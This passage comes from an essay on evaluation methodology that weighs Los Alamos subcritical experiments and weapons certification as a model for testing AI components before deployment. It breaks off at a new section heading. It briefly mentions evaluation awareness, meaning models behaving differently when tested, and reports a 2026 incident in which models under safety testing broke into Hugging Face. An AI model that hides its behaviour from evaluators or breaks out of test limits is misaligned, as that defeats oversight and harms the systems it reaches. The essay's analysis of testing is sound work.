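# Testing AI components before full deployment: the comparison with subcritical experiments at Los Alamos

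## The Los Alamos experiments and the case for copying them

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, needed to know how much nuclear material would sustain a chain reaction. Adding material until a chain reaction began would have been unsafe, so they measured assemblies that could not sustain one and worked out how far these were from doing so. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem that looks similar. They want to know whether a system is dangerous before they release it, but the only complete trial of the system is the release. The wartime experiments suggest testing parts of an AI system in isolation and inferring how the whole will behave. Whether this is a good approach for AI depends on what the physicists did and why it worked.

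### Chain reactions, and why the laboratory had to measure them

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus may split and release two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Many neutrons escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed without splitting a nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, accounts for these losses. It is the average number of neutrons in one generation of the chain for each neutron in the previous generation. As Summerscales (2023) explains in *Calculating Criticality*, an assembly with k below 1 is subcritical, and its neutron population shrinks exponentially. At exactly 1 the assembly is critical and the population holds steady, and above 1 it is supercritical and the population grows exponentially.

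A subcritical assembly is not inert, though. If experimenters supply neutrons from an outside source, each one starts a short chain, and the chains get longer as k approaches 1. Detectors can pick up the difference, so it is possible to learn about the critical point without reaching it. (A "critical assembly", slightly confusingly, is any arrangement of nuclear material that experimenters build to study at or near that point, whether or not they take it all the way.)

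k is a property of the whole arrangement. Specialists in criticality safety keep a list of what affects it, which Summerscales gives as mass, absorption, geometry, interaction, concentration, moderation, enrichment, reflection and volume, with temperature as an extra. So a piece of metal can be safely subcritical on an empty bench and go critical when someone puts a reflector next to it, meaning a material that sends escaping neutrons back in.

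In principle the theorists could have calculated all this by taking the probability of each thing a neutron might do on meeting a nucleus (these probabilities are called cross sections) and integrating to find the critical size. But they lacked reliable inputs: at the start of the project nobody knew how many neutrons a plutonium fission releases, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson et al., 2021), and the early measurements often used milligram samples. The physicist Robert Serber warned in the *Los Alamos Primer*, the laboratory's introductory text, that "the critical masses will have to be determined by actual test." J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, wanted to hear at once if the experiments seriously changed the estimates.

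Los Alamos used measurements to correct theory rather than replace it. Otto Frisch, who ran many of the criticality experiments, described how this worked in a 1969 talk reproduced in *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021). The first separated uranium-235 to arrive went into a compound that, Frisch said, "would never make a useful bomb". His group measured it anyway, because the theorists could run their calculations for the same compound and see how far off they were, and in which direction. The laboratory then applied the corrected theory to the weapon, since the raw test result for the compound would have been of little use to a bomb designer.

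### What "tickling the dragon's tail" refers to

The phrase began as a joke about one experiment. It now covers three practices, and they carried very different risks.

The most cautious of the experiments is the approach from below. Enrico Fermi used it in 1942 on Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor. As the pile grew, his team measured the neutron activity at its centre and plotted the inverse against the number of uranium layers. The inverse falls towards zero as the pile nears criticality, so they could predict from the plot which layer would make the pile go critical. Los Alamos applied the same logic to its own assemblies. Every step before the last is subcritical, and often the series stops before reaching criticality. The method is also non-destructive, which mattered in 1945 because, as Frisch recalled, the chemists were waiting to get his uranium back and turn it into metal for bombs.

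Frisch's own drop experiment, which he proposed in October 1944, was meant to produce a prompt chain reaction that his group could survive. Most of the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they come out almost instantly. A small fraction, the delayed neutrons, come out later. A reactor needs the delayed neutrons to reach criticality, which keeps its power changing slowly enough for people to control, whereas a bomb has to work on prompt neutrons alone. Frisch's group would build an assembly with a hole in the middle and let the missing piece fall through, making the whole critical on prompt neutrons for a few milliseconds.

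He was absent when the laboratory's coordinating council discussed the plan, but colleagues told him afterwards that Fermi had nodded and that Richard Feynman had chuckled and compared it to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. In Wellerstein's *Here be dragons* (2015), Feynman heard of the idea from Frisch himself, but in both accounts the remark was about this experiment, which became known as the Dragon. The work took place between January and July 1945, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Experiments with the Dragon Machine*.

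The Dragon deliberately went above critical, but only "very slightly", in Frisch's words. Before any drop, his group ran a series of static subcritical experiments to find the limit, and the pulses then lasted about as long as the theory had predicted. The experiment was designed to be non-destructive and mostly was. Wellerstein notes that one burst, near the end of a run of increasingly strong ones, blistered and swelled the uranium blocks but exposed nobody.

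Most people now probably picture the hand-run tests, in which experimenters moved neutron reflectors around a plutonium core while listening to a detector. They meant to stay subcritical, but twice something slipped and the assembly went past critical, killing Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946. The core survived both accidents intact, so these tests were also non-destructive in the narrow sense. Over time the name spread. *"Manhattan" Season 2, Episode 6*, a guide to a television drama from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, uses it for the laboratory's criticality experiments in general.

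Only the subcritical experiments have the features needed for the comparison with AI. "Tickling the dragon's tail" is a poor model for testing that stops short of danger, because the name refers to an experiment that deliberately went past criticality. That experiment was tolerably safe because a subcritical series had come first.

### Did the physicists test part of a core?

Many of the early experiments at Los Alamos were subcritical simply because there was not yet enough material to reach criticality. Enriched uranium and plutonium did not start arriving until late 1944, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe experimenters taking new measurements each time more came in. Every test without a reflector was subcritical until the laboratory built its first critical assemblies of that kind, in 1951 with uranium and in 1954 with plutonium. The partial results were still good enough for the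 laboratory to cancel the last and largest uranium sphere it had planned, both because of what the next largest had shown and because the schedule was tight.

These partial assemblies were smaller amounts of the same material in much the same shape, and the physicists had a theory of what happens as a sphere of that material gets bigger. They were not testing several different parts and adding up the results.

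Testing "one ring" of a core makes sense as shorthand for testing a partial assembly, though it does not describe the well-known Los Alamos tests. The plutonium core in the two fatal accidents did consist of two hemispheres and a ring, but the tests used the whole core and varied the reflector around it.

After the war, Los Alamos began experiments that were closer to tests of separate parts. According to Paxton's history of the laboratory's remote-controlled test site, *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1978), work there began in April 1947 with subcritical measurements for weapon safety. Staff tested weapon components and complete weapons to learn whether they could go critical by accident during handling, storage or transport. They also measured the interaction between artillery shells, to help write the rules for storing them. The safety question was narrow, and where neighbouring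 objects might affect each other, the staff measured them together.

### Components, whole systems and full-scale trials

A component of an AI system is a part that can be tested on its own. It can be a piece of software, a subtask of a larger task, or one agent in a group. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. A component test evaluates one component apart from the system it will work in. A whole-system test evaluates all the components together before release, in conditions close to real use. A full-scale trial runs the complete system in real conditions, which means exploding a nuclear weapon or deploying an AI system.

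Component tests are easy to confuse with whole-system tests because so much AI evaluation focuses on the model. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer for policymakers, gives the fundamental question as how safe a given AI model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines such assessments as procedures for determining whether a frontier model, one of the most capable available, has abilities that could increase risks to public safety. But people usually use a model with tools, instructions and other software, and sometimes alongside other agents, so even a thorough test of the model may be only a component test of the deployed system.

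The Rover programme, in which Los Alamos worked on reactors for rockets from 1955, shows why all three kinds of test are worth having. In Paxton's account, the staff usually began with rough assemblies that they could rearrange, moved on to an accurate mockup, then checked the actual reactor at the laboratory before it went to Nevada for its operating test. The mockups for the first reactor of one series, Kiwi-B4, had given no sign of trouble, but the laboratory check showed that the real reactor was too reactive to put together as designed. The staff had to replace some of its fuel with inert material and add a neutron absorber. They eventually traced the problem to moisture from the air, which had reacted with the uranium compound in the fuel.

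### The argument in five premises

No published author appears to argue for testing AI components on the model of the subcritical experiments, though comparisons between AI and nuclear history are common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain, and sorts them into four areas, none of which is component testing: early development of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Informal writing comes a little closer. *Testbed evals*, a LessWrong essay, starts from aerospace, where engineers test components in vacuum chambers and on vibration rigs because launching a rocket to test them is expensive. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) also draws on spaceflight. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* discusses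 Los Alamos, but its subject is the wartime worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The nearest published comparison counts against copying the Los Alamos experiments. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells Fermi's experiment as a warning about AI. Fermi said in advance which withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. The radioactivity then doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes before he shut the pile down. The essay points out that a pile past the threshold does not behave like the smaller piles that came before it. It argues that Fermi was safe because he understood the process, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. This is an objection to extrapolating from small tests without a theory, but it leaves open whether component tests could help build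 one.

Since nobody has written the positive argument down, it has to be reconstructed. A fair version has five premises:

1. The part is the same thing alone as in the whole.
2. Results on the parts can be combined to predict the whole.
3. A measurement shows how near a threshold is before anyone crosses it.
4. Full-scale trials have checked predictions of this kind.
5. The test is harmless.

If all five premises hold for AI, developers can learn from component tests how a complete system will behave and how much room is left before it becomes dangerous. The premises can fail separately, and some failures matter more than others. Without premise 2, for instance, a component that behaves badly on its own is still a reason to worry, but a set of components that each behave well is much less reassuring than it seems.

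Premise 1 looks safest in physics, since a uranium nucleus responds to a neutron the same way whatever surrounds it. Even so, Kiwi-B4 went wrong because its fuel had changed chemically. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Physicists do not take premise 2 for granted in their own field. Los Alamos has data on how chlorine-35 absorbs neutrons in isolation, which are relevant to its work with plutonium solutions. It still ran a three-week series of experiments in December 2021 to see what chlorine does inside a fissile assembly, as Summerscales reports.

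The difficulty with premise 3 is what counts as a threshold. Every assembly goes critical at k = 1, a threshold set by physics. In AI developers' safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarises, a capability threshold is a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a "gate" beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. By that definition, the same model can be past the gate for a skilled attacker but not for a novice, so there is no single distance to the gate to measure.

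The nuclear record supports premise 4 most strongly, which is why modern subcritical experiments in Nevada can rely on decades of earlier explosions. But the record also includes serious prediction errors. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its predicted yield because an ingredient that the designers had treated as inert reacted.

The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin count against premise 5 in physics, and an incident in July 2026 counts against it in AI. During safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

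## What a subcritical measurement shows

Premise 3 holds in reactor physics. Experimenters can measure a safely subcritical assembly and calculate how far it is from the critical point. The same arithmetic shows why a test of one part can miss what happens when two parts sit close together.

### From neutron counts to a distance

Suppose an outside source puts one neutron into an assembly. On average that neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. As long as k is below 1 the generations shrink, and the total is finite:

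M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

M is the total multiplication: the number of neutrons the assembly produces, counting the original, for each one the source supplies.

| k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

Reactor-physics notes on nuceng.ca (2004) compare a subcritical core to an amplifier with gain M. Unless the core is deeply subcritical, most of its neutrons come from fission rather than the source. The same increase in k raises M more when the core is closer to critical. Raising k from 0.50 to 0.51 increases M by about 2 percent, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles M.

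But M is hard to extrapolate because it goes to infinity at the critical point, and it is hard to judge from a steepening curve exactly where that will happen. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives this as the reason Fermi's group plotted their results a second way. The inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k, so it reaches zero at the critical point. Experimenters do not need to know k in advance, because they can extend the line of inverse counts until it hits zero.

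*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the figures for Chicago Pile-1. Each night Fermi's team left indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They added no neutron source, because uranium emits a few neutrons by itself. The foil's activity rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. The inverse of the activity, which Fermi adjusted for the pile's increasing size, fell from 390 to 9.5 over the same layers. It was on course to reach zero at about layer 56, and the builders stopped at layer 57.

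The routine has not changed much. Newswise describes a plutonium experiment in Nevada that Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories spent five years preparing. The team started with an amount they were certain was subcritical and counted neutrons. They added a little, counted again, and repeated this until the neutron population was high enough to require remote assembly. From then on, a machine brought two subcritical parts together while the team sat in a control room, and they separated the parts before each addition. Each time, they plotted the data and checked whether the assembly was still following their predictions. The assembly eventually became critical and stayed critical for an hour.

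Such experiments depend entirely on instruments. A visitor to Los Alamos National Laboratory's criticality centre in Nevada watched one over a video feed and saw no sign of the moment the material went critical, according to the laboratory's account. The laboratory also reported that the centre brought a new microreactor design, ZiaCore, to criticality at zero power and high temperature in April and May 2026.

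### Why the plotted line can mislead

The line is straight when plotted against k. But experimenters do not know k, so they plot against something they control, such as the number of layers or the distance between two pieces. k need not rise evenly with that quantity, and the plot is usually a curve, according to a Los Alamos conference paper, *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*.

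One reason is that two sources can emit the same number of neutrons and still produce different readings. A neutron that starts near the middle of an assembly has more chances to cause a fission before it escapes than one that starts near the edge. The paper corrects for this with a factor that compares the multiplication from the actual source with the multiplication from an imaginary source distributed like the fissions in a self-sustaining chain reaction.

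If the curve flattens as it falls, a straight line through the early readings reaches zero too soon, and the experimenters err on the safe side by thinking they are closer to criticality than they are. If the curve steepens, the error is dangerous because they think they are further from criticality than they are.

Fermi's curve bent in the safe direction, so extrapolating from his early readings predicted the critical point too early rather than too late. A straight line through his readings at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at about layer 49, seven layers early, whereas a line through layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56. The early readings showed roughly where the critical point was, but he got a precise answer only when the pile was nearly there. This seems like an important qualification to premise 3, because the method gives warning from a distance, but only a crude one until the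 experimenters are close to the point they want to avoid.

Measuring k is also difficult because k describes the whole core, while detectors count neutrons only in particular places. Gaveau, Jaekel and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem in *The criticality of multiplicative processes* for reactors that stay subcritical and use a particle accelerator to supply neutrons. The position of the source affects where the neutrons are, which makes it harder to infer k from local counts.

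### Why safe readings carry over

Extrapolating beyond all of one's data is usually risky, and it works here for reasons that are fairly specific to neutrons.

A single number, k, describes how close a reactor core is to criticality, while AI evaluators may have no comparable number to track. To define k, one can divide the core into small cells and write a matrix that gives, for each pair of cells, how many next-generation neutrons appear in one for each neutron in the other. When the matrix is applied repeatedly, almost any starting pattern of neutrons settles into the same shape, which then grows or shrinks by a fixed factor in each generation. That factor is k, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Gaveau and colleagues prove that tracking neutrons by generation gives the same critical point, k = 1, as tracking them over time.

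The physics is also the same on both sides of the critical point. At k = 0.99 and at k = 1.01, a neutron meets the same kinds of nuclei and has the same probabilities of splitting them. The only difference is whether the chains die out on average. Measurements below the critical point can therefore predict what will happen just above it, at least at low power. Because M climbs steeply before k reaches 1, the experimenters can see that they are approaching the critical point in time to stop.

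Data are still needed. Catherine Percher, who leads the Livermore series, told Newswise that her field has a book of about 5,000 benchmark experiments for checking its computer models, and that only 2 percent of those experiments cover neutrons of intermediate energy. When a material lacks benchmarks, planners have to leave bigger safety margins, which cost money and can rule out an operation.

### Two safe units that are critical together

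Suppose two identical units each have k = 0.8. Alone, each is well below critical, with an M of only 5, and 100 neutrons become 80 in the next generation and then 64. When the units are near each other, some neutrons leak out of each and cause fissions in the other. If each neutron in one unit leads, on average, to 0.25 neutrons in the other, and both units start with 100 neutrons, each unit has 105 in the next generation, 80 from its own neutrons and 25 from the other's. The pair therefore has a k of 1.05, and the chain reaction grows.

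A test of one unit alone does not reveal this. The neutrons that would have reached the neighbour escape, so the experimenters measure M = 5 whatever they later put beside the unit. With a weaker link of 0.1, the pair would be at 0.9 and safe. Because the unit gives the same result in both cases, testing it more carefully would not show whether the pair is safe.

The outcome is still predictable, because at low power neutrons do not affect one another. Gaveau and colleagues assume this in their model, which makes the equations linear. The 80 and the 25 add up to 105 with no correction for the two groups being present together. So a physicist who knows the geometry and the materials can calculate the 0.25 and add it to the 0.8. (The example assumes that the neighbour leaves the 0.8 unchanged. A real neighbour may also reflect neutrons back, but a physicist can calculate that too.) The prediction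 depends on a theory of how the parts affect each other, which tests of the parts in isolation cannot provide. If AI agents change one another's behaviour, simple addition like this may not work.

Real reactors have the same structure. *Observations Regarding the Construction of Multipoint Kinetics Models from Observational Data* (Howey, Valocchi and Price, 2026) uses a three-region model of a sodium-cooled reactor. Each region has a value between 0.92 and 0.94 when counting only the neutrons it produces from its own. The links between regions are only about 0.03 to 0.04 each, but they bring the whole reactor just above critical.

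Such links are hard to measure. Physicists have several established ways to measure how far a whole reactor is from critical, but Howey and colleagues say that no established experimental procedure exists for the links. In the two-unit example, if the units start with unequal numbers of neutrons, the total is multiplied by 1.05 (0.8 plus 0.25) each generation, and the difference between them is multiplied by 0.55 (0.8 minus 0.25). Someone who observes only the pair needs both factors to work out the link, but after ten generations less than 0.3 percent of the difference is left. In the simplest model of the three-region reactor, which leaves out delayed neutrons, the equivalent signals fade within a fraction of a millisecond.

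If the units can be separated, an easier way to find the interaction is to measure one unit alone, measure the pair, and subtract, which gives 1.05 − 0.8 = 0.25. The subtraction is this simple only because the units are identical and their effects add. Still, the example is a decent argument for running component tests and whole-system tests on the same system, since neither identifies the interaction by itself.

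### Chicago Pile-1: theory first, then the test

Los Alamos mostly tested smaller amounts of the same material. Fermi's group in Chicago came closer to testing different parts and combining the results. They built thirty subcritical piles before the final one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The final pile contained several lattices (regular arrangements of uranium in graphite) that differed in the form of uranium and the grade of graphite. Smyth reports that the group had measured the three main lattices separately and found multiplication factors of 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03. These values are for a lattice of infinite size, which no neutron can escape.

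To predict the real pile, the physicists had to take a weighted average of the lattices and then allow for leakage. Fermi weighted each lattice by its volume times the mean square density of neutrons in it, because a lattice in the middle, where neutrons are plentiful, matters more than the same volume at the edge. When he compared the result with the finished pile, he found that the separate tests had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low.

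That is impressive accuracy, but the error was in the dangerous direction. The pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the designers had planned extra height in case the pile fell short of criticality. The separate tests were good enough to design the pile, but a team that had relied on them alone and stacked bricks to the planned height would have gone well past the critical point. Measurements of the growing pile prevented this. Before it was half complete, they indicated that the critical size was smaller than the design had assumed, and days before it was finished, Fermi could predict the critical point almost to the brick.

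The error of 0.003 or 0.004 in the separate tests was roughly half of a reactor's margin for error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the retelling of the experiment that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put this margin at 0.65 percent, the distance between k = 1 and the point where prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Within the margin, growth can be very slow. Smyth says that with a control rod slightly out from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. Beyond the margin, the power rises too fast for anyone to react. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the reactor "explodes", which is fair if it means a violent power surge rather than a blast like a bomb's. Fermi took k to 1.0006, which used less than a tenth of the margin.

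Yudkowsky and Soares credit the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding, and the events of 2 December 1942 mostly support this. As his colleague George Weil withdrew the last control rod in steps, Fermi pointed to where the trace on the chart would level off, and according to the U.S. Department of Energy history, he was right every time. He knew about delayed neutrons before he relied on them. A series of subcritical measurements would not have shown him how wide a margin they gave, because extending the line to zero only locates k = 1.

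Their account gives less credit to the precautions, stressing how few of the usual visible safety measures the pile had. Fermi's group used theory to predict how the pile would behave, but they also prepared for the theory to be wrong. They had an automatic control rod, an emergency rod on a rope that a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe, and a squad waiting to flood the pile with a neutron-absorbing solution. Fermi notes that any one of the cadmium strips in the pile was enough to make it subcritical. The automatic rod shut the pile down that morning because someone had set its trigger too low.

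The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, called the decision to run the CP-1 experiment in a crowded city a "gamble". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that the experiment could have gone wrong, for example if some unknown effect had raised k as the neutron population grew. Subcritical measurements would not have revealed an effect that appears only at high intensity. Fermi limited the risk from such effects by shutting the pile down at about half a watt.

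## How nuclear weapons are certified without explosive tests

Fermi could learn what he wanted from a pile running at half a watt, but a nuclear weapon works only at full power, so the United States used to check its designs by exploding them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), it carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, and none since. Today it certifies its weapons largely from tests of their parts. The modern programme is therefore a closer precedent for testing AI components than anything at wartime Los Alamos, and the best support for premise 4, that predictions of this kind have been checked in full-scale trials.

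### What replaced the explosions

The last US nuclear test took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Congress passed a temporary moratorium that year, and later presidents kept to it. In 1993 President Clinton set up stockpile stewardship, a programme for keeping the arsenal safe and effective without nuclear explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs it.

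Subcritical experiments supply the data on plutonium. In a tunnel complex about 300 metres below the Nevada desert, scientists use chemical explosives to compress the metal, but not enough to produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. X-ray machines and other instruments record what happens. Gibson's *Answers from underground* (2025), an article in Los Alamos's magazine, quotes a physicist there who calls these experiments "our only source of ground truth" on plutonium under such conditions. NNSS, the organisation that runs the site, reported that the 34th experiment since 1992, in May 2024, "performed as predicted" and returned data on more than 200 channels. The plan is to reach about three experiments a year by the end of the decade.

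Supercomputers combine such data with physicists' other knowledge to calculate what a whole weapon would do. Hoagland told the Senate Armed Services Committee in a 2025 opening statement that El Capitan, installed at Lawrence Livermore the year before, was running full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons.

The weapons also need monitoring because they change with age. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, explains in Science News' *Calls to restart nuclear weapons tests stir dismay and debate among scientists* that plutonium's radioactivity constantly damages its crystal structure and leaves helium behind. The United States has made few new plutonium cores since 1989, and those in the arsenal are decades old. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told senators in May 2026 that his agency runs more than 1,000 tests a year on the stockpile, covering "all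 kinds of components" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security*, 2026).

Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess all this evidence and report to the president and Congress on whether any technical problem requires an explosive test, among other things. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told Science News that the answer had always been no, but that it could change if weapons began to deteriorate unexpectedly. An explosive test therefore remains available as a fallback. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) puts the preparation time at 24 to 36 months, or six to ten months for a simple test.

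### How these experiments differ from the wartime ones

The Nevada experiments are subcritical in the same sense as those of the 1940s, but otherwise the two have little in common. Frisch's group measured stationary assemblies, and the chemists got their uranium back afterwards. The Nevada experiments blow up the sample, so they are non-destructive only in the sense that no nuclear explosion takes place. Staff carry them out inside steel vessels, then move each vessel to the end of a tunnel and seal it off permanently.

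The wartime physicists plotted 1/M to find out how far an assembly was from critical. Most of the Nevada experiments instead record how plutonium moves and changes density under an explosive shock, because the simulations need those figures. With ZEUS, a machine that Los Alamos expects to have working within a few years, physicists will again measure how close a sustained chain reaction is, this time as the plutonium implodes.

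Another new machine, Scorpius, should begin operating in the early 2030s. One of its directors told Gibson that it will test full weapons assemblies and show "how everything interacts in a real device". So a programme with 80 years of physics to draw on is spending heavily to move from component tests towards whole-system tests.

### What the old explosions contribute

A subcritical experiment checks only part of a simulation, so it does not show that a weapon would work. Physicists use the simulation to predict the rest. They can check the whole simulation by running it for a past explosive test and comparing the result with what the instruments recorded at the time.

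The record of 1,054 explosions is useful partly because the testers measured much more than yields, which makes it a much stronger check on a simulation. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes an American team's 1988 visit to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The shaft their hosts showed them was about three feet across. American shafts were typically eight to ten feet across, which left far more room for instruments.

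Still, full-scale tests teach less than one might expect. Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist at Berkeley, told Science News that it is very hard to use an explosive test to prove a hypothesis wrong. Each test was expensive and laborious, so the designers wanted it to succeed. When it did, they learned mainly that the whole weapon worked. In a laboratory, scientists can repeat an experiment with small changes and make it fail on purpose to find the conditions under which it stops working. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the testing era, told Gibson that nuclear testing was "the world's biggest shortcut" because it let people skip the details.

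Jeanloz gives an example that bears on premise 2, that results on parts can be combined to predict the whole. Through decades of successful full-scale tests, physicists did not fully understand an interaction between two parts of a weapon, namely how much energy passes from the first stage to the second. They could accept this because a test would confirm that the weapon worked anyway. When the tests stopped, they had to replace their fudge factors with an explanation of the transfer, which they eventually produced.

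So premise 4 is true of nuclear weapons, but the explosions would not have been enough on their own. If physicists adjust a simulation until it matches an old test, it may contain two errors that cancel in that test but might not cancel in a weapon that has aged or has a new part. Scientists use small experiments to find out whether a simulation gives the right result because its physics is correct.

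### Whether this can go on indefinitely

Hecker does not think computers and small experiments can answer everything. Asked about people who say there is no scientific reason to test, he told Science News, "I disagree strongly." He points out that nobody quite knows how plutonium with decades of radiation damage will behave in an exploding weapon. Replacing the old cores would also leave uncertainty, because the new ones come from an updated manufacturing process. In a 2021 report, the physicist Michael Frankel and colleagues argued that simulation cannot be trusted forever, because past tests, including Castle Bravo, often gave yields above or below the prediction and "too many things have gone too wrong too often." Neither Hecker nor Frankel's group wants to resume testing now. Hecker thinks a test would have technical benefits, but that other countries, such as China, which has carried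 out only 45 tests, would follow and learn more from their tests than the United States would from its own.

People who have run the programme take the other side. Jill Hruby, who led the NNSA under President Biden, says its scientists understand nuclear weapons better now than they ever did during the testing years. Marvin Adams, her deputy for defence programmes, says they have always found better ways to answer their questions than an explosion. Hruby and Adams have a stake in the programme's reputation, but the energy-transfer work supports their claims.

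Senator Jack Reed told the May 2026 hearing that the laboratory directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need to test. These certifications are good evidence of the experts' confidence but weaker evidence that they are right, because no explosive test has checked any of the 25 judgements.

The sceptics' case will probably get stronger if the weapons change. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) counts seven warhead modernisation programmes under way, and a Senate bill would authorise up to two new or modified weapons. The service's earlier briefing notes that some analysts expect new designs to lead to demands for explosive tests. Designers can reduce the problem by staying close to designs they already know. Williams told senators, for example, that the warhead for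 a new sea-launched missile evolved directly from one the agency had just completed.

### The argument over resuming tests, 2025–2026

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Defense Department to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Four days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said this did not mean nuclear explosions. Defense Daily's *Trump: China, Russia Are Testing* quotes him describing "noncritical explosions" that test "all the other parts of the nuclear weapon". CISAC took him to mean subcritical experiments.

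The government did not fully settle whether to resume explosive tests. In March 2026 the nominee to lead US nuclear forces told senators that he saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). The same week Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, declined to rule out full-scale underground tests. At the May hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada pressed Wright for a yes or no. He said that "there is not a need for explosive testing" to ensure the weapons' reliability, but that the president might have "other reasons" to order a test. Williams supported him and called testing a "multidimensional problem", with political and geopolitical sides as well as a technical one.

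Those other reasons have little to do with premise 4. Some advocates want a test, or the ability to conduct one quickly, as leverage in arms talks or as a signal in a crisis. Mason told Science News that such a test might need few instruments, since "you're just trying to make the ground shake". Officials in this administration have given the same answer to the technical question as their predecessors.

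Part of the dispute is about what counts as a test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified, sets a "zero-yield" standard. The United States reads this as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, which leaves subcritical experiments legal. Adams dislikes the term because a few nuclei split even in an idle lump of plutonium, and he thinks other countries might draw the line elsewhere in good faith. The United States accuses Russia and China of violating the standard. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech given on 9 October, the director of the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. He also described an American explosive test as still only a threat. The underground blast that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve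 the detection of other countries' tests.

Williams (2026) told a House committee in April that the NNSA would no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on weapons production. In an interview with Salem (2026), *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*, he called the stewardship science essential but said it had come "at the expense of production". For 2027, the agency still requested $4.57 billion for the research programme that includes subcritical experiments, up from $3.31 billion.

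### What would count as a record for AI

The Nevada experiments are informative because scientists can draw on more than a thousand full-scale tests and a physical theory that lets them apply the results to a weapon nobody has exploded. Anyone who cites stockpile stewardship in favour of testing AI components needs to explain what would replace the full-scale tests and the theory.

Past AI deployments are the obvious counterpart to the nuclear test record, and in some ways they are better. The nuclear record stopped growing in 1992, while AI developers keep releasing systems. The public uses those systems in ways no tester would have thought of, and developers can log much of what happens.

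But a history of deployments can show that component tests work only if developers compare what happened after release with predictions they made from the tests beforehand. Frankel's group could point to surprises in the nuclear record because the designers had predicted a yield. Testing the parts, releasing the system and seeing nothing terrible happen provides much weaker evidence. For example, if a component test has correctly passed four models in a row as safe, a test that passes every model would have the same score.

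To know whether a test works, developers would need to see what happens when a system fails it and goes into use anyway. A responsible developer will not release that system, so the most informative cases are missing from the record. Weapons designers were able to get this evidence by exploding a doubtful design in the desert without using it in a war, but an AI system can't be tried at full scale without putting it into use.

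The record also comes from earlier systems. A new model may come from a different training process, work with different tools and have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and experience with those predecessors doesn't show how it will use them. Each new model is therefore more like a new warhead design than an old warhead with an ageing core. Developers could make the record more relevant by changing less between releases, as weapons designers do, but competition pushes them to change more. They also lack a theory like the one that relates old explosive tests to modified weapons. It is a separate question whether forecasting the results of large AI tests from small ones can fill that gap.

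The testers also fear different failures. Stockpile stewards mostly check whether an old weapon will still work as designed, while AI evaluators often check whether a new system will do something nobody intended. That is closer to what went wrong at Castle Bravo in 1954, when the United States had already set off dozens of nuclear explosions.

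## What counts as a component of an AI system

AI developers who want to test the parts of a system separately first have to decide what the parts are. The designers of Castle Bravo had a list of ingredients, although they misjudged one of them. Premise 1, that a part is the same alone as in the whole, may hold for some ways of dividing an AI system and fail for others.

### Software, subtasks and agents

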